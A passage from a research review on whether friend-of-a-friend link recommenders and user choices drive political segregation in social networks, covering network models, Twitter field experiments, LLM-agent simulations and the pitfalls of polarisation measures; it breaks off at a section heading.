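Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a fraction f of everyone's ties run between them. Pick a person with two friends. Those friends are on different sides only if exactly one of the two ties crosses the divide. The chance that the first crosses and the second doesn't is f(1 − f), and the reverse case is equally likely, so

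cross-group share of friends of friends = 2f(1 − f)

In a sparse network, hardly any of these pairs already have a tie, so the formula also gives the cross-group share of open triangles. This share exceeds f when 2(1 − f) is greater than 1, which means f is below one half.

| Existing ties | Open triangles | Randomly chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
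| 40% | 48% | 50% |

In a deeply divided network, open triangles (two people with a shared friend but no tie to each other) are almost twice as likely as existing ties to cross the divide, but very few do. If no ties cross the divide, no open triangles do either. A recommender that relies on shared friends can therefore add ties between groups that already have some, but it can't create the first one.

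The formula leaves out the effect described at the start of this section, that people on the same side are often friends already. In the block model, this matters only when the network is dense. If p is 40% and q is 10%, a fifth of ties are between groups, and 32% of friends of friends are on different sides. But 40% of the same-side pairs already have a tie, compared with 10% of the cross-group pairs. Removing the pairs that already have a tie leaves only open triangles, of which 41% are cross-group. If p and q are a thousand times smaller, the share stays at 32%. Real social networks are sparse overall but contain many tight clusters, so the effect may be larger in them than in the block model.

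### Better than what?

Abebe and colleagues proved that closing a random open triangle raises the expected cross-group share exactly when p is greater than q. This holds for any number of large groups, whatever their relative sizes. The proof uses the fact that a new tie raises the share if it is more likely to cross groups than the existing ties are. When p is greater than q, closing a random open triangle also raises a minority's average eigenvector centrality relative to the majority's. This measure gives people high scores if their contacts have high scores.

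Their second theorem, however, is that when p is greater than q, closing a random open triangle raises the cross-group share by less than adding a tie between two random unlinked people would. In the city where 20% of ties cross the dispute, random friend-of-a-friend suggestions therefore lead to more mixing than the existing ties alone but less than random introductions would, as in the town of eight.

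People who get no suggestions from a platform still make friends, and they don't pick them at random. A third result comes closer to this situation than the other two comparisons do. It compares closure with adding a tie that favours same-group pairs by a factor γ. With two equal groups, both mix the city equally well when γ is about 2.1. If Ana's unaided choices would favour her own side by more than that, random friend-of-a-friend suggestions bring her more opponents than she would find by herself.

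Ties in the city favour people's own side by four to one, but some of that imbalance may come from closure rather than preference, as it may have for the political blogs that Asikainen and colleagues examined. If Ana's underlying preference is only about two to one, random friend-of-a-friend suggestions would make almost no difference to how mixed her new ties are, so the four-to-one ratio alone doesn't show that the recommender adds ties between groups.

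### Networks that keep growing

Platforms constantly gain users, so Abebe and colleagues also studied a growing network, using a model by the economists Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers. Each newcomer first makes N_S ties within their own group and N_D ties with other groups. The newcomer then adds N_F ties to people those first contacts already link to, finding a fraction α of them through first contacts in their own group. With two groups, the cross-group share eventually settles at

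[N_D + (1 − α) N_F] / [N_S + N_D + 2(1 − α) N_F]

Suppose every newcomer makes ten ties. If all ten come from the first stage, eight within the group and two outside it, 20% of the ties are between groups. If only five do, four within and one outside, and the other five come through friends of friends with α at 0.8, the share rises to about 29%. The number of ties is the same in both cases, so the increase can't be due to people having more contacts. Here closure also produces a larger share of ties between groups than if people kept choosing contacts as they did at first, which they might plausibly do.

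In the model, if a platform briefly steers newcomers towards more first contacts in the other group, later newcomers meet some of those contacts through friends of friends, which prolongs the effect. With the numbers above, about a fifth of the effect on the cross-group share remains after the network has grown tenfold, compared with a tenth without closure.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, added an explicit recommender to a similar model and compared each simulated network with what it would have become without one. They started with 100 people in two equal groups, each person slightly preferring their own group, then added five newcomers at each step and had users accept half of all suggestions. Random friend-of-a-friend suggestions lowered homophily, while a recommender that matched people by their embeddings raised it. Both effects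 shrank only slowly after the suggestions stopped, because newcomers kept meeting people through ties that the recommender had created.

In one simulation, friend-of-a-friend suggestions reduced homophily in the minority but increased it in the majority. The minority preferred its own members, while most of the majority's direct ties were with the minority. A majority member's friends of friends in the minority were often friends already, which left mostly other majority members to suggest. Excluding existing friends is supposed to mix a divided network, but it has the opposite effect for people who already have most of their ties outside their group.

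### The dispute over preference

Asikainen and colleagues found that closure magnifies people's preference for their own group. Abebe and colleagues reply that this result depends on how Asikainen and colleagues' model defines closure. In that model, people favour their own group as strongly when choosing friends of friends as when choosing strangers, so the preference is built into closure. Abebe and colleagues kept the own-group preference when people choose strangers, but made them equally willing to accept friends of friends from either group.

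That change reverses the result. In the example where closure cut the share of ties between groups from 30% to 17.5%, the revised model raises it to about 46%. If every meeting came through a friend of a friend, the share would reach 50%, unless the groups started with no ties between them.

Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about how people behave, specifically whether Ana still prefers her own side when the stranger is a friend of Finn's. Abebe and colleagues argue that closure should mean only the effect of having a shared contact, and they cite a 2006 study of an evolving social network by Gueorgi Kossinets and Duncan Watts to support treating all open triangles alike. This definition is reasonable, but a platform can't separate the effect of the shared contact from the user's preference, because the user who sees the suggestion also decides whether to accept it.

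Abebe and colleagues tested their growth model on citations between scientific papers, treating fields of study as the groups. They used more than 1.5 million papers from 2015 to 2020 and the 4.7 million citations among them. They sorted the major fields into six clusters and fitted the model to each. A citation could count as closure only if the paper also cited another paper that cited the same work. When a citation could be interpreted in several ways, they gave each interpretation equal weight. In every cluster except artificial intelligence, the share of citations that crossed fields approached the level the model predicted.

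They then set closure to zero in the fitted model and concluded that closure accounted for 3–5% of the integration between fields. This contribution is small, and the estimate depends on the model being right, since nobody observed the same literature without closure. Citations also lack much of what makes social divisions hard to cross, such as loyalty to a group.

### Less segregation, more inequality

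*Network Inequality through Preferential Attachment, Triadic Closure, and Homophily* (Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) presents a model called PATCH that allows for both kinds of closure and includes preferential attachment, the tendency to link to people who already have many ties. The simulated networks had 5,000 people, a fifth of them in a minority. Each newcomer made three ties. The first could be with anyone, and each of the others had a set chance of being with a friend of a friend.

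In PATCH, more closure reduces segregation when newcomers choose among friends of friends at random, as Abebe and colleagues would expect. It makes no difference if newcomers favour their own group in this choice as much as they do elsewhere. Asikainen and colleagues found that closure amplified segregation under that second assumption, and Bachmann and colleagues call PATCH's failure to reproduce this surprising. A preference for one's own group in the closing step is therefore not enough by itself to make closure increase segregation in every model.

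In most of the simulations, closure also made the number of ties per person more unequal. People with many ties are contacts of many others, so they turn up more often as friends of friends and gain still more ties. The main exception was a network in which newcomers otherwise sought out popular people but chose among friends of friends at random. There, closure replaced a strong pull towards popular people with a weaker one, and inequality fell. Zhang and colleagues found that their friend-of-a-friend recommender reduced inequality at first but increased it in the long run. A platform could therefore become better mixed while a few accounts receive much of the new attention.

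Bachmann and colleagues tested which version of closure is more realistic by fitting PATCH to five decades of collaboration and citation among physicists and collaboration among computer scientists, with men and women as the two groups. In every dataset and every decade, the best fit was the version in which people favour their own gender and popular colleagues even when choosing among friends of friends. This is evidence against Abebe and colleagues' assumption, but it is indirect because the method compares summary statistics of whole networks rather than observing individual choices. Gender in science may also be a poor guide to party politics.

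### Real suggestions are not random

The block model also assumes that everyone on a side is equally likely to have ties across the divide. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, studied friendship networks in which some people had extreme preferences about the gender of their friends. Such people make friends of friends similar in gender even where friends are not. When someone of either gender befriends only women, for example, those women are friends of friends of one another.

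This can overturn the 2f(1 − f) result. Suppose everyone in the city has the same number of friends, but four people in five have 5% of their friends on the other side and the fifth has 80%. On average, 20% of ties still cross the dispute. But two friends of the same person are usually on the same side as each other, whether that person has 80% or 95% of their friends on one side. Only 14% of friend-of-friend pairs are then on different sides, compared with 20% of existing ties.

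A bigger problem for this view is that platforms don't pick open triangles at random. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024) describes a system that gathers profiles, including friends of friends and members of the user's groups, and ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with them. It predicts whether the user will send a request and whether the other person will accept. For users in the United States, one signal is the ratio of mutual friends to total friends, which resembles the Jaccard index. Instagram also uses the number of mutual friends, according to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*.

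In a divided network, ranking by shared friends or predicted acceptance tends to move people on the user's own side up the list. The theorems therefore describe the shortlist better than they describe the few names a user sees. For example, Ana's shortlist can be more mixed than her friends are, even if the top three names on it are all supporters of the dam.

How much this matters depends on how heavily the ranking relies on shared friends. Dantas Franco and colleagues simulated a recommender that mixes shared contacts with similarity of opinion. When it matched people strongly by opinion, adding a weak reliance on shared contacts kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme. Opinions were most moderate when similarity of opinion had between half and three-quarters of the weight. They note that this agrees with Abebe and colleagues. But when the recommender relied strongly and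 mainly on shared contacts, the network broke into one tightly connected majority and many small opposing communities. Meta lists the signals it uses but not their weights, so its description doesn't show which case is closer to Facebook.

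## The view that users do most of the sorting themselves

According to this view, users favour their own side so strongly in choosing whom to follow and whom to drop that the network divides regardless of what the platform suggests. A link recommender can put Finn at the top of Ana's list, but Ana decides whether to follow him, ignore the suggestion or block him, and she can unfollow him later.

Since a snapshot of the network can't show why ties formed, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control who approaches whom.

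### Who gets a follow back

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, created eight near-identical bot accounts that posed as people, four as Democrats and four as Republicans. They randomly assigned one account to follow each of 842 users, all of whom had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, and recorded who followed back. Because the accounts were strangers to the users and followed them first, neither old friendships nor Twitter's suggestions could explain a difference in follow-backs between the Democratic and Republican accounts.

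Users followed back accounts from their own party nearly three times as often as accounts from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5), which implies rates of about 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in this preference. The team had planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter stopped its accounts from following anyone new after two days.

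The accounts also retweeted partisan posts, so users may have followed them back for the news rather than to connect with a person. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, tested this on 3,013 users by making some accounts look human and labelling others as bots. Users were 17.9 points more likely to follow back an own-party account than an other-party one when the accounts looked human, but only 4.7 points more likely when they were labelled as bots. Most of the preference therefore concerned the person users thought they were connecting with. Users were 8.1 points more likely to follow back an ally, and 9.9 points less likely to follow back an opponent, than a politically neutral account.

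In this experiment, the researchers also took more care to exclude the recommender. They had each account block the users assigned to the other accounts, so that Twitter could not suggest the account to those users. They removed every follow-back as it came in, so that later users would not see a mutual contact.

Some users block opponents rather than just ignoring them. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, found that users blocked accounts from the other party 12 times as often as accounts from their own, though blocking was rare in both cases (roughly 6% compared with 0.5%). In a second experiment, users blocked opponents about four times as often as neutral accounts. Democrats blocked opponents more than Republicans did, perhaps because the Republican accounts had retweeted lower-quality and more toxic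 material.

All these field experiments studied politically active people. Someone who uses the platform mainly for football may care much less about a stranger's party.

### What a shared contact adds

Friends of friends often become friends, but they also tend to have similar interests and more chances to meet. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, isolated the effect of having a shared contact. They describe their steps in *The invisible handshake* (2025), a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute.

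In the town example, an account run by the researchers follows Ben, who follows it back. Ana already follows Ben. The account then follows Ana, and if she opens its profile, she sees that Ben follows it. For users in the control group, the researchers first removed Ben's follow by briefly blocking and unblocking him, so the profile showed no mutual contact. In another version of the control, the researchers followed Ana from an account that Ben had never followed.

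The experiment assigned Ana's version at random, so people who saw the mutual contact were, on average, no more similar to Ben or to the account than people who did not. Everyone also received the same single approach, so extra chances to meet can't explain the result. The control used an account Ben had never followed, in case removing his follow had an effect of its own.

A visible mutual contact raised follow-backs by 35%. According to the abstract of *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, the effect was larger when the user had interacted more with the shared contact, but substantially smaller than observational studies would suggest. The effect also looks small next to that of a shared party, which nearly tripled follow-backs, although the two experiments used different samples.

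The finding reflects both users' choices and what the platform shows them. Ana decides whether to follow the account, but she knows about Ben's follow only because the platform displays it. In a divided network, most mutual contacts are on the user's own side, so displaying them will tend to favour that side.

The experiment also does not settle the dispute between Asikainen and colleagues and Abebe and colleagues over whether people still prefer their own group when choosing among friends of friends, because it randomised the shared contact but not the account's party. Varying both at once would show whether a mutual friend makes an opponent as acceptable as an ally.

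### Unfollowing without knowing anyone's politics

People can also divide a network by cutting ties. In the simulation by Musco and colleagues, they drop contacts they disagree with. Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021) show in *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades* that a network can divide even if nobody knows anyone else's views.

Each person in their model belongs to one of two camps and trusts that camp's news outlet. In every round, both outlets cover the same story, and each gives it an importance s between 0 and 1. Each person has a fixed threshold θ. A few people check their outlet directly and react if s is above θ. The others react if the fraction of their friends who have reacted is above θ. Once reactions stop spreading, one person who reacted checks their own outlet's coverage. If the outlet gave the story an importance of θ or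 less, the person has overreacted and drops a random friend who also reacted. A new tie then forms between two random people.

Suppose the opponents' outlet rates a report about cracks in another dam at 0.9, and the supporters' outlet rates it at 0.2. Eva reacts, but Ben and Cleo do not. Ana's threshold is 0.3, and a third of her friends have reacted, so she reacts too. She then finds that her own outlet hardly mentioned the story. Eva is the only friend she can blame, so Ana drops her. Ana has lost her only tie across the dispute without knowing which side Eva is on.

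Over three million rounds, the simulated networks sorted by camp unless the outlets' coverage was almost identical. The pattern did not change significantly when new ties formed between people who had reacted alike instead of at random. In this model, sorting therefore comes mainly from the ties people break. Those who react most easily end up in the most one-sided circles.

Tokita and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Twitter over six weeks in 2020. They tracked 1,000 followers each of CBS News and USA Today, which cover stories similarly, and of Vox and the Washington Examiner, whose coverage diverges more. They recorded who stopped following each of these 4,000 users. Vox and Examiner readers lost followers from the other side faster than random unfollowing would predict (P = 0.002), while CBS and USA Today readers did not clearly do so. But the difference between the two pairs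 of outlets was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06), and the effect was small.

These data are consistent with the model, but they don't show why people stopped following an account. Someone who shares Vox articles reveals a lot about their politics, and a conservative follower may unfollow them for that reason. Algorithms could also strengthen the process. Tokita and colleagues note that personalised feeds would show people less similar news, which increases sorting in their model.

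### A platform of language-model agents

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, using language models to make the users' decisions. They based the users' personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The simulated users read short feeds, posted, reposted, and chose whom to follow.

After 10,000 steps, the network had an average E–I index of −0.84. This index is the number of ties between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total, so −0.84 means 8% of ties were between groups.

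Larooij and Törnberg say that this division arose without recommendation algorithms, which isn't quite true of their basic platform, because half of each feed consisted of popular posts by accounts the agent did not follow. But when they chose those posts by date instead, the network was no less divided. Showing agents more posts from the other party also made little difference. Of the six changes they tried, promoting posts that scored well on qualities such as empathy and reasoning mixed the parties most, raising the cross-group share to about 13%.

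This would be strong evidence that users divide networks under almost any feed if the agents behaved like people, but *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. The study used the same simulation framework and platform throughout and changed only the personas. When the personas stated each agent's party, its past vote, and which politicians and groups it loved or hated, almost no ties formed between the parties. Without these statements, the cross-party share of ties rose close to the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter, even though the agents still had ideologies and political concerns.

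No set of personas matched all the real-world figures. Removing the lists of loves and hates brought the agents' ratings of the parties into line with the survey, but the agents were still as one-sided as before in whom they followed.

This especially weakens the evidence from the feed tests. Agents that almost never follow an opponent will stay divided under nearly any feed, so a test on them could miss an effect that a feed would have on real people. A better test would compare the same feeds using agents that follow opponents about as often as people do.

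*LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) also finds that language models exaggerate political sorting. The researchers had models choose friends for 50 invented Americans. With the two more realistic of their three methods, cross-party ties were 66% and 82% rarer than expected by chance, compared with 47% in a sample of Twitter users. But *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus where real ones stay in conflict.

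LLM agents may predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news posts to the feeds of simulated users, who then engaged more with news, as people had in an earlier experiment. The simulation didn't test whether agents prefer to follow users on their own political side, and Li and colleagues regard such simulations as a supplement to human experiments, not a replacement.

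### Users choose from what the platform offers

The experiments with bot accounts show that politically active users have a strong preference for their own side. But they measured it with the recommender out of the way, so they can't show how much a recommender adds. Suppose users accept suggestions from their own side three times as often as suggestions from the other side. If a fraction o of suggestions is between groups, then

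cross-group share of new ties = o / [o + 3(1 − o)]

The table compares these users with users who have no preference.

| Cross-group share of suggestions | New ties, no preference | New ties, threefold preference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 8% |

The users' preference and the one-sided suggestions together lower the cross-group share from 50% to 8%, a fall of 42 points. With even suggestions, adding the preference lowers the share by 25 points, so users seem to cause about 60% of the fall. With one-sided suggestions, removing the preference raises the share by only 12 points, so users seem to cause about 30%. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single figure for the users' contribution. Facebook's 2015 comparison of feed ranking with user choice has the same problem.

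The split becomes even less clear when the recommender learns from users' choices. A recommender might start with even suggestions and then, in each round, copy the mix of ties that users have just accepted. If users have a threefold preference for their own group, the cross-group share of its suggestions falls from 50% to 25%, then to 10%, then to under 4%. A quarter of new ties would be between groups if the suggestions had stayed even, and half would be if users had no preference. Real recommenders don't copy choices this directly, but many train on them.

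The table also shows that suggestions matter even when users have a strong preference, since the same users form 8% or 25% of their new ties across the divide depending on what they see. Networks would divide regardless of what the platform suggests only if users cancelled out its influence. They might do this by becoming pickier about opponents when they see more of them, or by following opponents and dropping them later.

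A platform could test this view by randomly assigning some users to suggestions that are always 20% cross-group and others to suggestions that are always 50% cross-group, then tracking their follows, unfollows and blocks for a year. If users cancel out the platform's influence, the two sets of users should end up with similarly divided networks. If the mix of suggestions matters, the networks should stay different. To measure the effect of retraining, the platform could give a third set of users a recommender that starts at 50% but retrains on their choices. If their networks became more divided than those of users kept at 50%, the extra division would come from the feedback between users and the recommender, and it would make little sense to attribute it to either alone.

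## Different measures of division give different answers

The three views can coexist partly because researchers count different ties. In *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) built two networks from the same set of about 250,000 tweets with political hashtags, posted in the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. One network linked users to those they retweeted, and the other linked users to those they mentioned or replied to. Political talk looked sharply divided in the retweet network and much more mixed in the mention network.

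An algorithm then split each network into two clusters using only the ties, and Conover and colleagues read the tweets of 1,000 users to find out their politics. In the retweet network, one cluster was 93% right-leaning and the other 80% left-leaning. In the mention network, a single cluster held 98% of the users, 52% of them on the right and 40% on the left. Retweets between left- and right-leaning users occurred at 3–5% of the rate expected if users ignored politics, and mentions at 68–77%.

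Their explanation is that partisans add the other side's hashtags to their posts. Opponents who come across such a post rarely pass it on, but some answer it. Consistent with this, users who mixed left-wing and right-wing hashtags had more mentions across the divide. Many of the messages disparaged the other side, so the mixing in the mention network does not indicate goodwill. Both networks consist of engagement ties, so neither shows whom these people followed.

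Retweet networks are sometimes less divided than networks built from other ties. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter whose network of relations was segregated while their retweet network was not. It also cites a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where reposting promoted polarisation and commenting fostered consensus.

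### Six scores for one town

Researchers who agree on which ties to count can still score the same network differently. In the town with the dam, two of the ten friendships are between groups, so the cross-group share is 20%.

The E–I index ("external" minus "internal") puts the same information on a scale from −1, when every tie is within a group, to 1, when every tie is between groups. The town scores (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. Larooij and Törnberg used this index for their simulated platform. *Counteracting Filter Bubbles with Homophily-Aware Link Recommendations* (Warton, Volny and Xu, 2022) uses the version for a single person. Ana has one friend in the other group and two in her own, so her index is −0.33, while Dev's is −1.

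Neither number takes account of group sizes, so random ties in the town with 90 supporters and 10 opponents give an E–I index of −0.64. The adaptive E–I index corrects for this by using densities, the fraction of possible pairs that have a tie. If w₁ and w₂ are the densities within the two groups and b is the density between them,

adaptive E–I = (w₁ + w₂ − 2b) / (w₁ + w₂ + 2b)

On this measure, a higher number means more division. The supporters have 5 of their 6 possible friendships, the opponents have 3 of their 6, and 2 of the 16 possible friendships between the groups exist. Together, these counts give a score of 0.68.

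Modularity is the share of ties within groups minus the share expected if everyone kept their number of friends but the friendships were random. In a network of ten friendships, 12 of the 20 ends belong to supporters and 8 to opponents, so random pairing would put about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of ties within groups. The actual share is 80%, so modularity is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. In Conover and colleagues' data, modularity was 0.48 for retweets and 0.17 for mentions.

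The fifth measure, often called assortativity, is the correlation between people's opinions and those of their contacts across all ties. It can take into account how strongly people hold an opinion as well as which side they are on. If every supporter is scored 1 and every opponent −1, the correlation in the town is 0.58.

The random walk controversy score measures how easily someone on one side reaches the prominent people on the other. A walker starts at a random member of a side and follows random ties until it arrives at one of the best-connected accounts, the "influencers". If P_XY is the chance that a walk from side X ends at an influencer on side Y,

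RWC = P_XX P_YY − P_XY P_YX

A score of 1 means that no walk ends on the other side, and an undivided network is meant to score 0. The town's influencers, one per side, are Ben and Finn, who have four friends each. About 90.5% of walks from each side end on that side, so the score is 0.905² − 0.095² = 0.81.

If Ben falls out with Finn and befriends Gus instead, one between-group tie replaces another, so every measure that only counts ties by type stays the same. But the random walk score falls to 0.68. Walks stop at Ben and Finn, so no walk crossed the tie between them, whereas half the walks that start at Gus now end at Ben.

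If Ana and Eva instead soften their opinions to 0.5 and −0.5 and everyone keeps the same friends, only the correlation changes. It rises, even though the two sides now disagree less.

| Measure | Original town | Ben swaps Finn for Gus | Ana and Eva soften |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group share | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| E–I index | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Adaptive E–I index | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Modularity | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
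| Opinion correlation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Random walk controversy | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Polarization Is It?*, help make sense of such results by separating three aspects of polarisation: how extreme opinions are, how far similar people cluster together, and how few ties join the opposing groups. Opinion correlation mainly captures clustering, and the adaptive E–I index mainly captures the lack of ties between groups. When Ana and Eva soften, extremeness falls while clustering rises, so two researchers measuring different aspects could correctly report opposite trends in polarisation.

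### High scores in random networks

Some polarisation scores are high even when a network is not divided. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested eight scores on 203 Twitter networks, mostly from the 2019 Finnish election. They randomised the ties in each network while keeping each account's number of ties the same, used an algorithm to find two groups in the result, and scored it again.

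A network around the hashtag #leadersdebate, from the 2015 British election, had a random walk score of 0.57, while its shuffled versions averaged 0.27. The network for the Finnish hashtag #translaw scored 0.68, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. Judged by raw scores, #translaw looks more divided, but its network was less divided than expected by chance. Even after shuffling, networks with fewer than four ties per account averaged about 0.45.

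This happens because most studies have no data on who is on which side. They use an algorithm to find two groups with few ties between them, and in a sparse network it will find such groups by chance. Very well-connected accounts make the problem worse for the random walk score, because they can trap the walker on the side where it started.

Salloum and colleagues' correction is to subtract the average score of the shuffled networks:

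corrected score = observed score − mean score of shuffled versions

This gives 0.30 for #leadersdebate and −0.06 for #translaw. They checked the correction against labels assigned by reading the tweets. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the raw scores' performance at separating polarised topics from the rest ranged from 0.20 to 0.53. The correction improved this performance by 38% to 220% and put the simple E–I indices among the best, so the choice of score mattered less than the comparison with chance.

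Conover and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2011. They found a modularity of 0.48 for retweets, which was 11 standard deviations above the average of 1,000 shuffled networks, compared with 2 for mentions. The comparison with shuffled networks is needed because modularity can reach about 0.5 in sparse random networks when an algorithm picks the groups, so 0.48 would be weak evidence of division by itself.

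The problem particularly affects research on link recommenders, which add ties. Most of these scores fall as a network becomes denser, so a recommender could appear to reduce division only because it made everyone better connected.

Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, object that subtracting a random baseline afterwards is a makeshift fix, and that it is unclear whether people should keep their group labels in the shuffled networks. They tested the correction on artificial networks where the right answer was obvious. One was a ring in which each person's two neighbours were on the other side, so a good score should be negative. The correction moved some negative scores towards zero or above it.

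They also traced the bias in the random walk score to walks that start at an influencer and so end immediately. In the town, a quarter of walks start at Ben or Finn, and leaving these walks out lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.75. Preti and colleagues propose a replacement that treats every account as a possible source of information. Its advantage is that its expected value is zero when ties and labels are random. On the Finnish networks, it separated polarised topics from others about as well as the old score did.

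Modularity and the adaptive E–I index were high in Salloum and colleagues' random networks but zero in Preti and colleagues' because the two papers assigned people to groups differently. Salloum and colleagues used an algorithm that chose groups to fit the ties, whereas Preti and colleagues assigned the labels at random. These two measures are therefore much more trustworthy when people's sides are known from another source than when they have to be inferred from the network.

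### Who is on which side

Few platforms record their users' politics, so researchers have to infer it. Hartmann and colleagues list the usual clues: the political slant of the news sites people link to, the politicians they follow, their hashtags, the groups they are active in, and the wording of their posts. Reading posts by hand is slower but can work well. An outside judge relabelled 200 of the users in Conover and colleagues' study, and agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was high on who was left or right (0.80 and 0.82) but much lower on who was undecidable (0.42).

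Random errors in assigning people to groups make a network look more mixed than it is. Suppose a city has two equal groups and a method assigns 10% of people to the wrong one. A tie is misclassified when exactly one of the two people has the wrong label, which happens 18% of the time. If 20% of ties actually cross between groups, the method will show 31%.

Labelling errors that depend on the ties make a network look more divided than it is. If most of a dam opponent's friends are supporters, an algorithm that infers views from friendships will label her a supporter and count her ties across the dispute as ties within a group. This could also hide the effect of a recommender. If Ana accepts many suggestions to follow opponents, a method that infers politics from follows may reclassify her as one of them, and her new between-group ties will be counted as within-group. Assigning labels before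 the recommender changes any ties, and keeping them constant afterwards, avoids this.

The E–I index also depends on how researchers count people with no clear side. Suppose a user has three contacts on their own side, one on the other and four neutral ones. If neutral contacts count as outsiders, the user's index is 0.25, which suggests a preference for the other side. If they count in the total but as neither internal nor external, as Warton and colleagues prefer, it is −0.25. If the researcher drops them, it is −0.5.

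Warton and colleagues also rescored Conover and colleagues' networks using left, right and neutral labels instead of the clusters an algorithm had found. The retweet network's score barely changed, at 0.475, but the mention network's score fell from 0.17 to 0.11. Some of that fall may come from using three groups instead of two, but it also fits the finding that the clusters in the mention network had little to do with politics.

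Stępień and colleagues audited seven families of polarisation measures and found none that passed every applicable check. Minorities tended to score as more polarised than majorities built in the same way. When people's opinions depended on their contacts, changing only the majority's size or density could also change a minority's score. It is debatable whether this second result is an error, since a minority whose opinions have shifted has changed, and Stępień and colleagues acknowledge that calling it unfair is an assumption. Either way, it would be risky to compare a small party's score with a large one's and attribute the gap to a recommender.

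### What the reviews find

The choice of measure partly predicts a study's conclusion. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies that defined echo chambers by homophily and used records of online behaviour usually found them, while studies that measured what content people came across usually did not, especially surveys that also covered television and newspapers. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies found the same split between behavioural records and survey answers.

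Both kinds of finding can be true of the same person, who may retweet only allies and still see opponents' views on the evening news. Most of the 76 studies show that like-minded users cluster, which would be expected under all three views, so those studies are not specific evidence against recommenders. The sample also over-represents Twitter and Facebook, whose data were easiest to get, and elections and other moments of conflict, when people are likely to be most divided.

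In *Consensus or conflict?*, Sadiq and Shukla (2026) reviewed 60 studies of recommenders published between 2020 and 2025. They found that the evidence weakens along the supposed chain from algorithm to attitude. It was most extensive and direct for the first link, that recommenders change which information people are exposed to.

The next link is feedback, in which people's reactions to one round of recommendations alter the next. Sadiq and Shukla counted a study as direct evidence only if it observed, traced or modelled this feedback, and 14 of the 60 did. Another 11 examined parts of the loop, 14 discussed it in theory, and 21 contained nothing on it. A simulation with a loop built into it counts as direct evidence, so not all of the first 14 show feedback on a real platform.

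Support was weakest and least consistent for the last link, that recommenders make attitudes more polarised. Results varied with the method. Simulations more often produced polarisation, experiments with users tended to find effects that depended on circumstances, and audits found clustering or steering but did not measure attitudes. Few studies followed real users for long, although a feedback loop needs time to build up.

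Some of this weakness may come from how the review was done. The main search looked for "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "selective exposure", but not "polarization". A second search with that word found more studies, which Sadiq and Shukla used to check their categories but did not add to the 60. In addition, many of the 60 studies are about news or other content rather than ties between people. The review is good evidence that researchers have not shown the whole chain, but much weaker evidence that the last link doesn't exist.

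### Choosing a measure

The most direct way to measure a link recommender's effect is to compare the share of cross-group ties among follows that come from its suggestions with the share among follows that similar users form without them. A division score for the whole network responds slowly because new ties are a small part of the total, and it also changes with the network's density.

The share of ties that cross between groups still needs a baseline that accounts for group sizes. One such baseline is Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two randomly chosen users belong to different groups. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) reports it alongside assortativity and the adaptive E–I index. Modularity or the adaptive E–I index is a better choice than the raw share for comparing whole networks with known groups of different sizes.

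Measures that can be calculated for each person are better suited to experiments. Users with and without the recommender belong to the same network, which has only one modularity, but each user has their own E–I index. Comparing the two groups' E–I indices is still imperfect because, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, the choices of users who get recommendations also affect those who don't. If a suggestion leads Eva to follow Ana and Ana follows back, Ana's index changes even if she is in the control group.

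The random walk score, or its replacement by Preti and colleagues, can be used to measure whether information from one side can reach the other. Salloum and colleagues advise reporting the raw score alongside its average in random networks, because the corrected number is hard to interpret alone. Opinion correlation suits disputes where people hold views of different strengths, but only if the researcher has measured those views separately from the ties.

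None of the six scores measures dislike, which still takes a survey or a reading of what people write to each other.

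## Why the models disagree

Two simulations can use the same measure of division and still reach opposite conclusions about recommenders. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the simulations: which network they start with, how the recommender scores candidates, what they compare it with, and which ties people drop to make room for new ones. If the simulated people can change their minds, the result also depends on how they influence one another.

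### One network, two recommenders

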